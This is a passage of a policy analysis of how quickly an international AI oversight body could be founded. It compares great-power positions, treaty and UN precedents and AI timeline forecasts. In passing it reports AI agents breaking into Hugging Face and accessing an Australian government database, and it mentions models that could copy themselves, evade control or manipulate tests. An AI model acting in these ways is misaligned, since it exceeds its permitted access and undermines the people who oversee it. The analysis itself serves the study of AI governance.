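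China's position is less clear. In April 2026 its envoy in Vienna said that China firmly supports the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). In May its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told a group of countries working on access to AI that global governance had to "keep pace with the times" (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, published by the foreign ministry). At the September meeting he warned against exclusive technology blocs and "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models.

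All of this is compatible with a UN body that spreads access to AI and writes voluntary standards, but it does not show whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China gives up little by supporting the UN as a forum while the United States is certain to refuse, so China's real position on inspections may become clear only if the United States changes its mind.

Britain is seeking common standards outside the Security Council. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the September meeting that AI companies were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are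 managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could supply some of an inspectorate's first staff.

A G20 compact would probably be a political commitment, like the 1986 Stockholm Document on military exercises, so it could take effect without ratification. But any permanent member of the Security Council could still block it, because all five belong to the G20, which works by consensus.

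Russia objected to dealing with AI in the Security Council. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to preserve their lead, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), an account of the speech by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that he wanted AI-assisted cyberattacks handled in the UN's new permanent forum on information security, and military AI in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Russia would accept a wider dialogue if it were between governments and ran by consensus. Each state would decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

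| Permanent member | Position on new AI institutions | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| France | Wants a global governance mechanism | The UN |
| United Kingdom | Wants common standards and independent checks on developers | The G20 |
| China | Supports UN-led governance and opposes exclusive blocs | The UN |
| Russia | Wants each state to decide how to control AI | Specialised forums that work by consensus |
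| United States | Opposes new global governance structures | Talks with China and cooperation with allies |

A reluctant permanent member can let a resolution pass by abstaining. Russia and China abstained on the resolutions that created UNMOVIC and authorised the Gaza force. Russia might well abstain again if the United States and China jointly sponsored an AI inspectorate, since Russia has few leading AI developers to protect. The United States seems much less likely to abstain on a resolution that would give inspectors a legal right to enter American companies.

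### What the companies and the Secretary-General asked for

The experts and executives who briefed the Council in September asked for more than most of its members did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, and systems that let states assess advanced models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

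In Xinhua's report of their remarks, none of the three described the body that would do this work or how states would create it. Amodei's verification system would need most of what an inspectorate needs, including access to models and a way to protect secrets. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be easier to agree on, since almost all states already accept a ban on biological weapons. But it would be among the hardest rules to check, because the 1972 treaty banning them has no inspection system.

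All four briefers asked for some way of reporting AI incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast reporting and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei wanted governments to be notified of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did. Britain's proposed compact would also have developers report incidents quickly.

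That makes incident reporting the most likely subject of a fast multilateral agreement. An obvious model is the convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which entered into force 184 days after Chernobyl with three states, partly because it did not require them to admit inspectors. An AI version would be harder to verify in one respect, because an AI company may be the only one to know what its agents did, whereas radiation crossing a border reveals a nuclear accident that a government has concealed.

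On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States would first agree on common baselines for advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Guterres said that AI companies also had to be accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

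This is a fuller outline of an oversight system than any permanent member gave in September, but Guterres left open whether a resolution or a treaty should create it. He has no vote in the Council, his term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor might not take up the idea.

### The steps open to the Council now

*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the Council's permanent members are too divided to create a dedicated subsidiary body on AI. It finds them too divided even to put a new item on the Council's agenda, a smaller step that would not give anyone the right to carry out inspections.

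The paper finds five gaps in how the Council deals with AI:

- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
- It has hardly worked out when an AI-related danger would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39.
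- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The centre recommends adapting what the Council already has. It suggests regular briefings on AI, attention to AI in reports on individual countries, and a bigger role for expert groups in monitoring violations that involve technology. It also says the Council should clarify how AI relates to Article 39. The centre expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it, but thinks using AI to support peacekeeping and conflict prevention would be less contentious.

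Clarifying Article 39 would help a future inspectorate most. If Council members had already agreed on what kind of AI incident threatens the peace, they could go straight to deciding on measures in a crisis. They might agree on a definition sooner than on an inspectorate, because the definition would not commit anyone to vote for an inspectorate. But a government that wants to keep AI out of the Council also has good reason to oppose the definition.

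The Council has since taken one small step to address its lack of expertise. A new informal group of experts on technology and security held its first meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a group can inform members but cannot bind states or send inspectors. The Council's work on AI is therefore still about as limited as Security Council Report found it in March 2026.

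Three of the four members that pushed hardest for Council action have left or will soon leave. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Slovenia's term ended that day, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so only France will remain. Even when all four were on the Council, the statement did not have the support of nine members, the number needed to adopt a resolution.

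The NYU centre also sees a slower benefit in the Council's debates. When governments keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control", it can gradually become part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, and may later appear in a treaty. Custom can make it awkward for a government to defend an AI system that nobody controls, but it cannot provide inspectors or give them access to companies.

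### Consensus in Geneva and majorities in New York

Russia's preferred forums have moved slowly on AI. In early September 2026, the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a consensus report. Repkin praised it for including a working definition of these weapons and common understandings on how international law applies to them. The definition is progress, but it came after more than ten years of talks.

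The report was also weaker than many governments wanted. The United States and Russia in effect blocked work on a legally binding agreement and had several provisions on human control removed from the text, according to Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. In November about 100 countries tried to start negotiations on a binding treaty and failed. The United States and Russia both prevented a treaty, though either could have done so alone in that forum.

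The General Assembly decides by majority and can move faster. In November 2026, one of its committees adopted a draft resolution on governing AI, proposed by Russia, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The text leaves out military uses, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Russia's delegation said that Western states had tried to prevent the draft's adoption.

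The Assembly can set up an advisory body this way, as it did with the scientific panel, but it cannot require a state to admit inspectors. The vote suggests that even a non-binding text on civilian AI now divides governments, since fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States rejects global governance of AI but has dealt with China directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The NYU centre calls it a narrow deal. In the same month, Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

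Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

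An arrangement of this kind needs no ratification and no Security Council vote, so it can be set up very quickly. The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed a memorandum to create it on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working 71 days later, on 30 August. The hotline let leaders exchange messages quickly but gave neither side any way to check what the other told it, and an incident channel has the same limit.

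It could still be a first step toward a stronger arrangement. To report incidents to each other, the two governments would have to agree on what an incident is, and officials who deal with each other regularly may find it easier to negotiate inspections later. The governments could then use their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF missile treaty.

Private ownership makes access harder to grant for AI than it was for missiles. The Soviet and American governments owned the missiles and could open most of the sites on their own authority. A US president who promised China access to a company's data centre would need the company's agreement or a law compelling it. So a deal that the two presidents could make without the Senate might still have to wait for Congress to pass that law.

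Little has been put in writing so far, either. A government can drop a spoken understanding without breaking a legal duty, and it can later deny what was agreed. The arrangement also gives third countries no rights. On the day of the September Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A channel between the United States and China would not have entitled Australia to earlier notice.

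Despite these weaknesses, the bilateral approach is the only one on which the two governments that matter most have recently moved closer together. It also matches how the fastest past cases worked. The United States and Russia settled Syria's chemical disarmament between themselves two weeks before the Security Council made it binding.

### What a treaty would create

One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. Its drafting committee started work in April 2022, and the Council adopted the convention about two years later, on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The first signatories included the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China or Russia.

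The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the required five governments had ratified on the opening day, it would have been in force on 1 January 2025, but it was still not in force in September 2025, a year after it opened. Earlier treaties with low thresholds have also been slow to take effect when few governments were in a hurry to ratify.

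The convention commits its members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each member chooses how to supervise this at home. Members report on what they have done to a conference of all the members, but the convention does not create an international inspectorate. It also does not cover activities that protect national security. These terms leave out nearly everything that made the chemical convention slow, which helps explain how more than 40 governments could agree on a text in two years.

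Proposals from outside government go much further. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, published an annotated draft treaty with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want states to ban the development of superintelligence. The book also calls for gathering the computing power that could train more capable systems at sites where observers from several signatory powers can monitor it.

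Inspectors could verify a ban of this kind more easily than a rule that lets some training continue. But it would require the most from the governments whose consent is hardest to get. If the treaty took effect without the United States or China, it would do little to stop either from building what it forbids, so its supporters have good reason to name both countries in the entry-into-force clause. The treaty then could not take effect until both ratified it, just as the test-ban treaty cannot take effect without India's ratification.

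The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has published a proposal for a framework convention on AI. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and institutions and negotiate detailed duties later in separate protocols. This usually gets a treaty into force sooner because the first text commits its members to little.

In the climate treaties, the difficult part took much longer than the framework. The framework convention of 1992 entered into force in under two years. Its first protocol with binding limits on emissions, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, took effect in February 2005, nearly eleven years after the convention did. An AI framework convention could establish a secretariat, regular meetings and perhaps a reporting system within a few years. The right to inspect would most likely be left to a protocol, which would need its own negotiation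 and ratifications.

Climate diplomats also used an entry-into-force rule that might suit an AI treaty. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The rule named no countries, so none held a formal veto. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could still take effect, but only if Russia ratified it, which gave Russia a great deal of leverage. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 needed 55 countries with 55% of world emissions, and it took effect in under eleven months because the largest emitters wanted it.

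An AI treaty could count computing power in place of emissions. The United States has about 75% of the power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China 15%, and everyone else 10%. That distribution makes the rule behave very differently from Kyoto's:

| Share of computing power required | Who must ratify |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Neither the United States nor China, if all the others join |
| More than 10% and up to 25% | At least one of the two |
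| More than 25% and up to 85% | The United States |
| More than 85% | Both |

A threshold of 55% would let the treaty start with the United States and without China, which would be unlikely to accept that threshold as neutral. A threshold above 85% would in effect name both countries as required members, though this would change if other countries built more data centres. The shares are uncertain, and governments would have an incentive to argue about how to measure them. No wording would change the fact that two countries own nearly everything the inspectors would inspect.

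### The case against a new agency

The United States objects to a global body with power over AI development partly because it could delay the benefits of AI for everyone. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in those benefits. The strength of this objection depends on what the body does. An agency that licensed every advanced model could slow the industry considerably, whereas one that counted chips and received incident reports would barely slow it. The United States also objects on grounds of sovereignty, and limiting the agency's powers does less to answer that concern, since any foreign inspector with a right of entry limits what a government can decide alone.

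Delangue told the Council that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and the rest of the world, and he argued for open-source tools that spread the technology more widely. An agency that restricted advanced AI to a handful of approved developers could make the imbalance worse. China expressed a similar concern when it warned about hegemony. But an inspectorate needs to know who has the most capable models, and open release makes that much harder, because anyone can copy a model once its files are public.

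Russia argues that a new body would duplicate the work of existing forums on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and could draw attention and staff away from them. This argument would be more persuasive if those forums had produced binding rules, but Russia helped keep the Geneva talks from producing any.

A better argument for waiting, which does not depend on national interest, is that tests of what AI models can do are still too unreliable to settle a dispute. An agency that certified models today might declare a dangerous system safe, and governments might then relax. Bengio replied to the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". Both points can be true, and together they favour starting with tasks that inspectors can already do, such as registering chips and collecting incident reports, and adding judgements about models when the tests improve.

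The White House has chosen domestic supervision, and AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026. National rules are quicker than a Security Council resolution or a treaty and can apply to companies directly. But each government doubts its rival's auditors. If the United States or China wanted to slow its own developers, it would have no independent way to check whether the other country's were slowing too.

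## Founding times set against AI forecasts

If governments started founding an AI inspectorate in January 2027, it would carry out its first inspection that April at UNSCOM's pace, or in 2044 at the Chemical Weapons Convention's pace. Many recent forecasts put the arrival of AI that outperforms human experts between 2027 and 2030, so the choice of precedent matters a great deal. The date when the United States and China become willing to start matters even more.

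### What forecasters expect

One of the detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

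The main new evidence was a study of one company, Anthropic, where the independent evaluation organisation METR spent three months, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. The size of the speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of one this large by November below 4%.

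Other short forecasts use different milestones. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years.

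DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has for years put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. He has used the term for AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do, a much lower bar than beating top experts. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

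| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that can replace the best humans | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | About 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
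| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips so much more efficiently that, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%.

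The short forecasts are less independent than they appear in the table. Lifland and colleagues, Patel, Mowshowitz and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, all rely on METR's report, so an error in it would affect all four. The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Within two months he thought it slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

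The methods behind these dates are still changing too. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. It adds that people interpret the trend so differently that their predictions can differ widely.

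Past accuracy gives some reason to take the short forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Stretching a one-year forecast from November 2026 by the same factor of one to three gives a range of late 2027 to late 2029.

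The AI Futures Project has predicted some AI progress too early and some too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. But METR's estimate implies that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

### Which milestone oversight has to precede

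For people who expect a software-only singularity, the deadline for founding an oversight body is the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that humans would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations of what was happening. Inspectors would depend on the same kind of explanations and know less about the company. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a system that can automate AI research, and perhaps the model itself. An inspectorate founded later might have to oversee several such systems in rival countries.

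If Erdil is right, automated research could come years before AI that beats every expert, and the later milestone would be the one to plan for. AI can be very good at research and still weak at other tasks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo thinks such weaknesses would disappear fairly quickly once AI was doing the research.

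If Cotra is right, one possible deadline has already passed. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic, rather than any government, set the threshold, and its policy determines what follows from crossing it.

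People also disagree about how dangerous powerful AI would be. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well it would treat humans and how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. Someone who expects AI to stay well behaved can accept a later deadline, or none. Experts in a survey cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If those figures are right, governments have much less reason to hurry than Christiano suggests.

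The deadline also depends on the inspectorate's job. An inspectorate that enforces a limit on training has to be working before a company trains a system the limit forbids, while one that collects incident reports is useful whenever it starts.

### A worked comparison

The time before an inspectorate starts work is a simple sum:

total delay = waiting time + founding time + set-up time

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It adds the time it took to found earlier bodies to a start date of 1 January 2027, or one or three years later if the United States and China are not yet willing.

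| Precedent | Founding and set-up | No waiting | One year of waiting | Three years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | 101 days | April 2027 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| INF missile treaty, national inspectors | 489 days | May 2028 | May 2029 | May 2031 |
| Test-ban treaty, interim secretariat | 3 years 2 months | March 2030 | March 2031 | March 2033 |
| UNMOVIC | About 4 years | Late 2030 | Late 2031 | Late 2033 |
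| Average treaty, to entry into force only | Just under 5 years | Late 2031 | Late 2032 | Late 2034 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years 2 months | March 2044 | March 2045 | March 2047 |

UNMOVIC's figure includes the year the Council spent agreeing on the body. If the Council adopted a finished resolution on 1 January 2027, a body set up as quickly as UNSCOM would make its first inspection on 9 March 2027, and one that took as long as UNMOVIC would make it in December 2029.

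If the founding process started without delay, only UNSCOM's pace would produce an inspection before 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks both of its milestones may well have been reached. After a one-year delay, no precedent's pace would produce an inspection before 2028, but UNSCOM's and the missile treaty's would still produce one before the end of 2029, the later end of Hassabis's range. After a three-year delay, even UNSCOM's pace would be too slow to produce one by the end of 2029. At the chemical convention's pace, inspections would start four years after Erdil's median date for full automation.

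Some of these dates are too pessimistic because the historical counts include time spent waiting for governments. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty waited more than seven years for the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Counting from August 1987, when it did, moves the first inspection from 2044 to October 2036. Counting from May 1991, when the United States gave up its right to retaliate with chemical weapons, moves it to January 2033. UNMOVIC was ready but shut out of Iraq for 749 days. An inspectorate that built its staff at UNMOVIC's pace, with no government keeping it out, could be ready by mid-September 2027 if the resolution passed on 1 January.

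Other dates are too optimistic as a guide to how soon an AI oversight body could carry out full inspections. UNSCOM's first team counted declared weapons in a defeated country, so the AI equivalent would be a small team counting chips in data centres that governments had already declared. The test-ban secretariat still has no right to carry out on-site inspections.

If an AI oversight body were founded at UNSCOM's pace, the United States and China would have to be willing by late September 2029 for a first inspection to take place before 2030. At the missile treaty's pace, they would have to be willing by the end of August 2028, about 13 months earlier.

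Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that the two governments become willing. The chance that they do so within *t* years is then 1 − 0.75ᵗ, which gives 38% by the missile treaty's cut-off and 54% by UNSCOM's. The months saved by the faster procedure therefore add 16 percentage points. If diplomacy raises the annual chance to 50%, the chance of meeting the missile treaty's cut-off rises to 68%, even with the slower procedure. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how shortening the wait can help more than choosing a faster procedure.

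Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed to make superintelligence go well.

A deliberate slowdown would postpone the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If inspections took as long to set up as they did under the missile treaty, a pause that began in January 2027 would have to last about 16 months before inspectors could check it. Until then, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence to know whether the other was complying. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival is held back too.

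### Is the Council route the answer?

UNSCOM's speed does not show that the Council route would be fast for AI. Its 101 days begin when the fighting in the Gulf War stopped, by which time the permanent members had spent months dealing with Iraq, and none of them was going to be inspected. In AI, two permanent members have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and one of them, the United States, opposes any new global body. The Council route can save time only after the United States, which has the most to lose from inspections, stops objecting.

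A crisis could lead the Security Council to agree sooner. In 2013 the Council made Syria's chemical disarmament binding 37 days after a sarin attack, although Russia had long protected Syria. A binding resolution on AI would apply to every UN member at once, whereas under a treaty, a company facing limits at home could move its training to a country that had not ratified it. One gap is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member.

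The crises so far have not been enough to produce an international oversight body. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A much worse incident might change American policy, but Wagman warns that it may be too late to intervene once a model can copy itself or evade control. If an American system did the damage in China, or a Chinese system did it in the United States, the two governments might also spend the first weeks blaming each other.

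If Washington and Beijing do reach an agreement, however, they would have little need of the Council to start quickly. The United States took 168 days to build its missile inspectorate. At that pace, an order given on 1 January 2027 would put inspectors in the field by mid-June, about two months later than at UNSCOM's pace, not counting the time needed to agree on terms. The missile treaty itself took longer, mostly because its negotiators had to finish a detailed text and the Senate had to approve it. An executive agreement could skip the Senate, although Congress might still have to give Chinese inspectors access to private companies.

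The Council's real advantages in that situation are reach and durability. A government can leave a two-country treaty by giving notice, as the United States did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council replaces it, and any permanent member can veto the replacement. A resolution would not guarantee access, since a government can shut out inspectors while still legally bound to admit them, as Iraq did. But an American or Chinese withdrawal would breach international law, whereas leaving a treaty with proper notice would not.

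The Council's procedure is the fastest, but most of the delay has other causes. The Council would probably be most useful as a second step, after the two governments have agreed on inspections and begun them with their own staff. They could then ask the Council to extend the rules to everyone else. The Syrian and Iranian agreements followed a similar order, with the terms settled before the Council voted.

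### Preparing before a crisis

Some of the work of founding and setting up a body can be done while governments still disagree. The time this saves varies a lot between texts, staff and tools.

A ready-made resolution would have saved UNSCOM's founders at most 34 days. A draft treaty could save more time, since the test-ban talks took over two and a half years even though governments had discussed a ban for decades. But a draft is useful only if it settles the points on which governments disagree. In early 1996, the test-ban negotiators had plenty of text but no agreed rule for entry into force.

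Wagman proposes preparing an agreement that should be easier to accept than a full treaty because no government would have to slow down when it signed. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on the development steps that must slow or stop when these appear. The signs could include AI doing much more of the research, growing attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in computing power.

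The METR report shows how hard the first of those signs would be to use. METR needed three months inside a company that had let it in, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. A government that wanted to keep going could cite the low end of that range. Three months is also a long time if automated research may be less than a year away. Wagman's idea would work better with signs that inspectors can measure quickly, such as computing power, though these track danger less closely.

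METR's visit to Anthropic is still encouraging, because outside evaluators spent months inside a leading company and published their conclusions with some details redacted. Governments could study how the two organizations handled secrets before writing their own access rules, although METR was not working for a foreign power.

Having trained staff ready can save more time than having a text ready. UNMOVIC's roster of trained experts let it return to Iraq within three weeks of getting stronger powers, and an AI roster could work the same way. Governments would name people from national AI institutes, export control agencies and nuclear inspectorates, train them together and leave them in their ordinary jobs until needed. China would have to take part from the start, because otherwise it might refuse to admit people from the roster.

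Work on the tools needs to start first, because some may take two to five years or more to build. If governments began funding tamper-proof monitoring devices in January 2027, Scher and Thiergart's estimates suggest the devices would be ready between 2029 and 2032. Waiting for a treaty before starting would delay them by the length of the negotiations. Governments can pay for this work now without accepting any limit on their own companies, and rivals could test each other's equipment to build confidence in it.

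Starting an interim body at signature would also save time, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But negotiations have to finish first, and for multilateral agreements since 1945 they have averaged 2.9 years. If talks opened in January 2027 and took the average time, and the secretariat started about six months after signature, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's did, it would begin work around May 2030.

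Such a body would also need the right to inspect, which the test-ban commission lacks. The negotiators could let the United States and China apply the inspection clauses provisionally from signature. A small technical secretariat could also start when the talks open, since willing governments can pay for one without a treaty. It could write inspection procedures and train staff while diplomats negotiated the rest, though the final text might change the rules it had prepared for.

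Waiting for better AI to do this work is risky, even though AI can already draft treaty language and could soon design monitoring equipment much faster than people can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that some challenges arise before such help is available and that some opportunities to act close early. The opportunity to persuade the United States and China to admit inspectors may well close early, because a government that believes it is about to pull far ahead has less reason to accept limits.

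### What haste costs

Rushing negotiations can delay an agreement. The test-ban negotiators rushed their entry-into-force clause, and it has kept the treaty from entering into force ever since. Haste can also leave gaps. UNSCOM's mandate, for example, did not ban missile research. An AI agreement with a similar gap could ban large training runs but leave companies free to work on methods that make such runs unnecessary.

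Hurried inspections could also leak the secrets that make AI dangerous. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed. If inspectors read code before trusted checking equipment exists, each government would have another way to learn its rival's secrets. Counting chips or confirming that a data centre is switched off carries much less of this risk, which is a good reason to start with those checks.

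Hassabis argues that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and prefers to wait until people understand the technology better. But at a summit in Dublin, he reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards. These views are compatible if governments start with measures they can easily correct. Officials can change a poor threshold in a chip register in a few months, whereas changing one fixed by treaty may require a new round of ratification.

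If Erdil's forecast is right, a strict halt in 2027 could hold back useful AI for more than a decade before the systems it was meant to prevent became possible. He thinks it is too early to pause. But he also gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any expert before 2029, and training a roster or building monitoring equipment would not slow any company down. The case for preparing therefore holds even if the AI Futures Project is wrong, which is much less true of the case for an immediate halt.

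To guard against hasty rules, a fixed date for reviewing them would be safer than an expiry date, because renewal could be vetoed. Governments could correct early mistakes while the inspectors kept working, and if a review failed, the old rules would stay in place.
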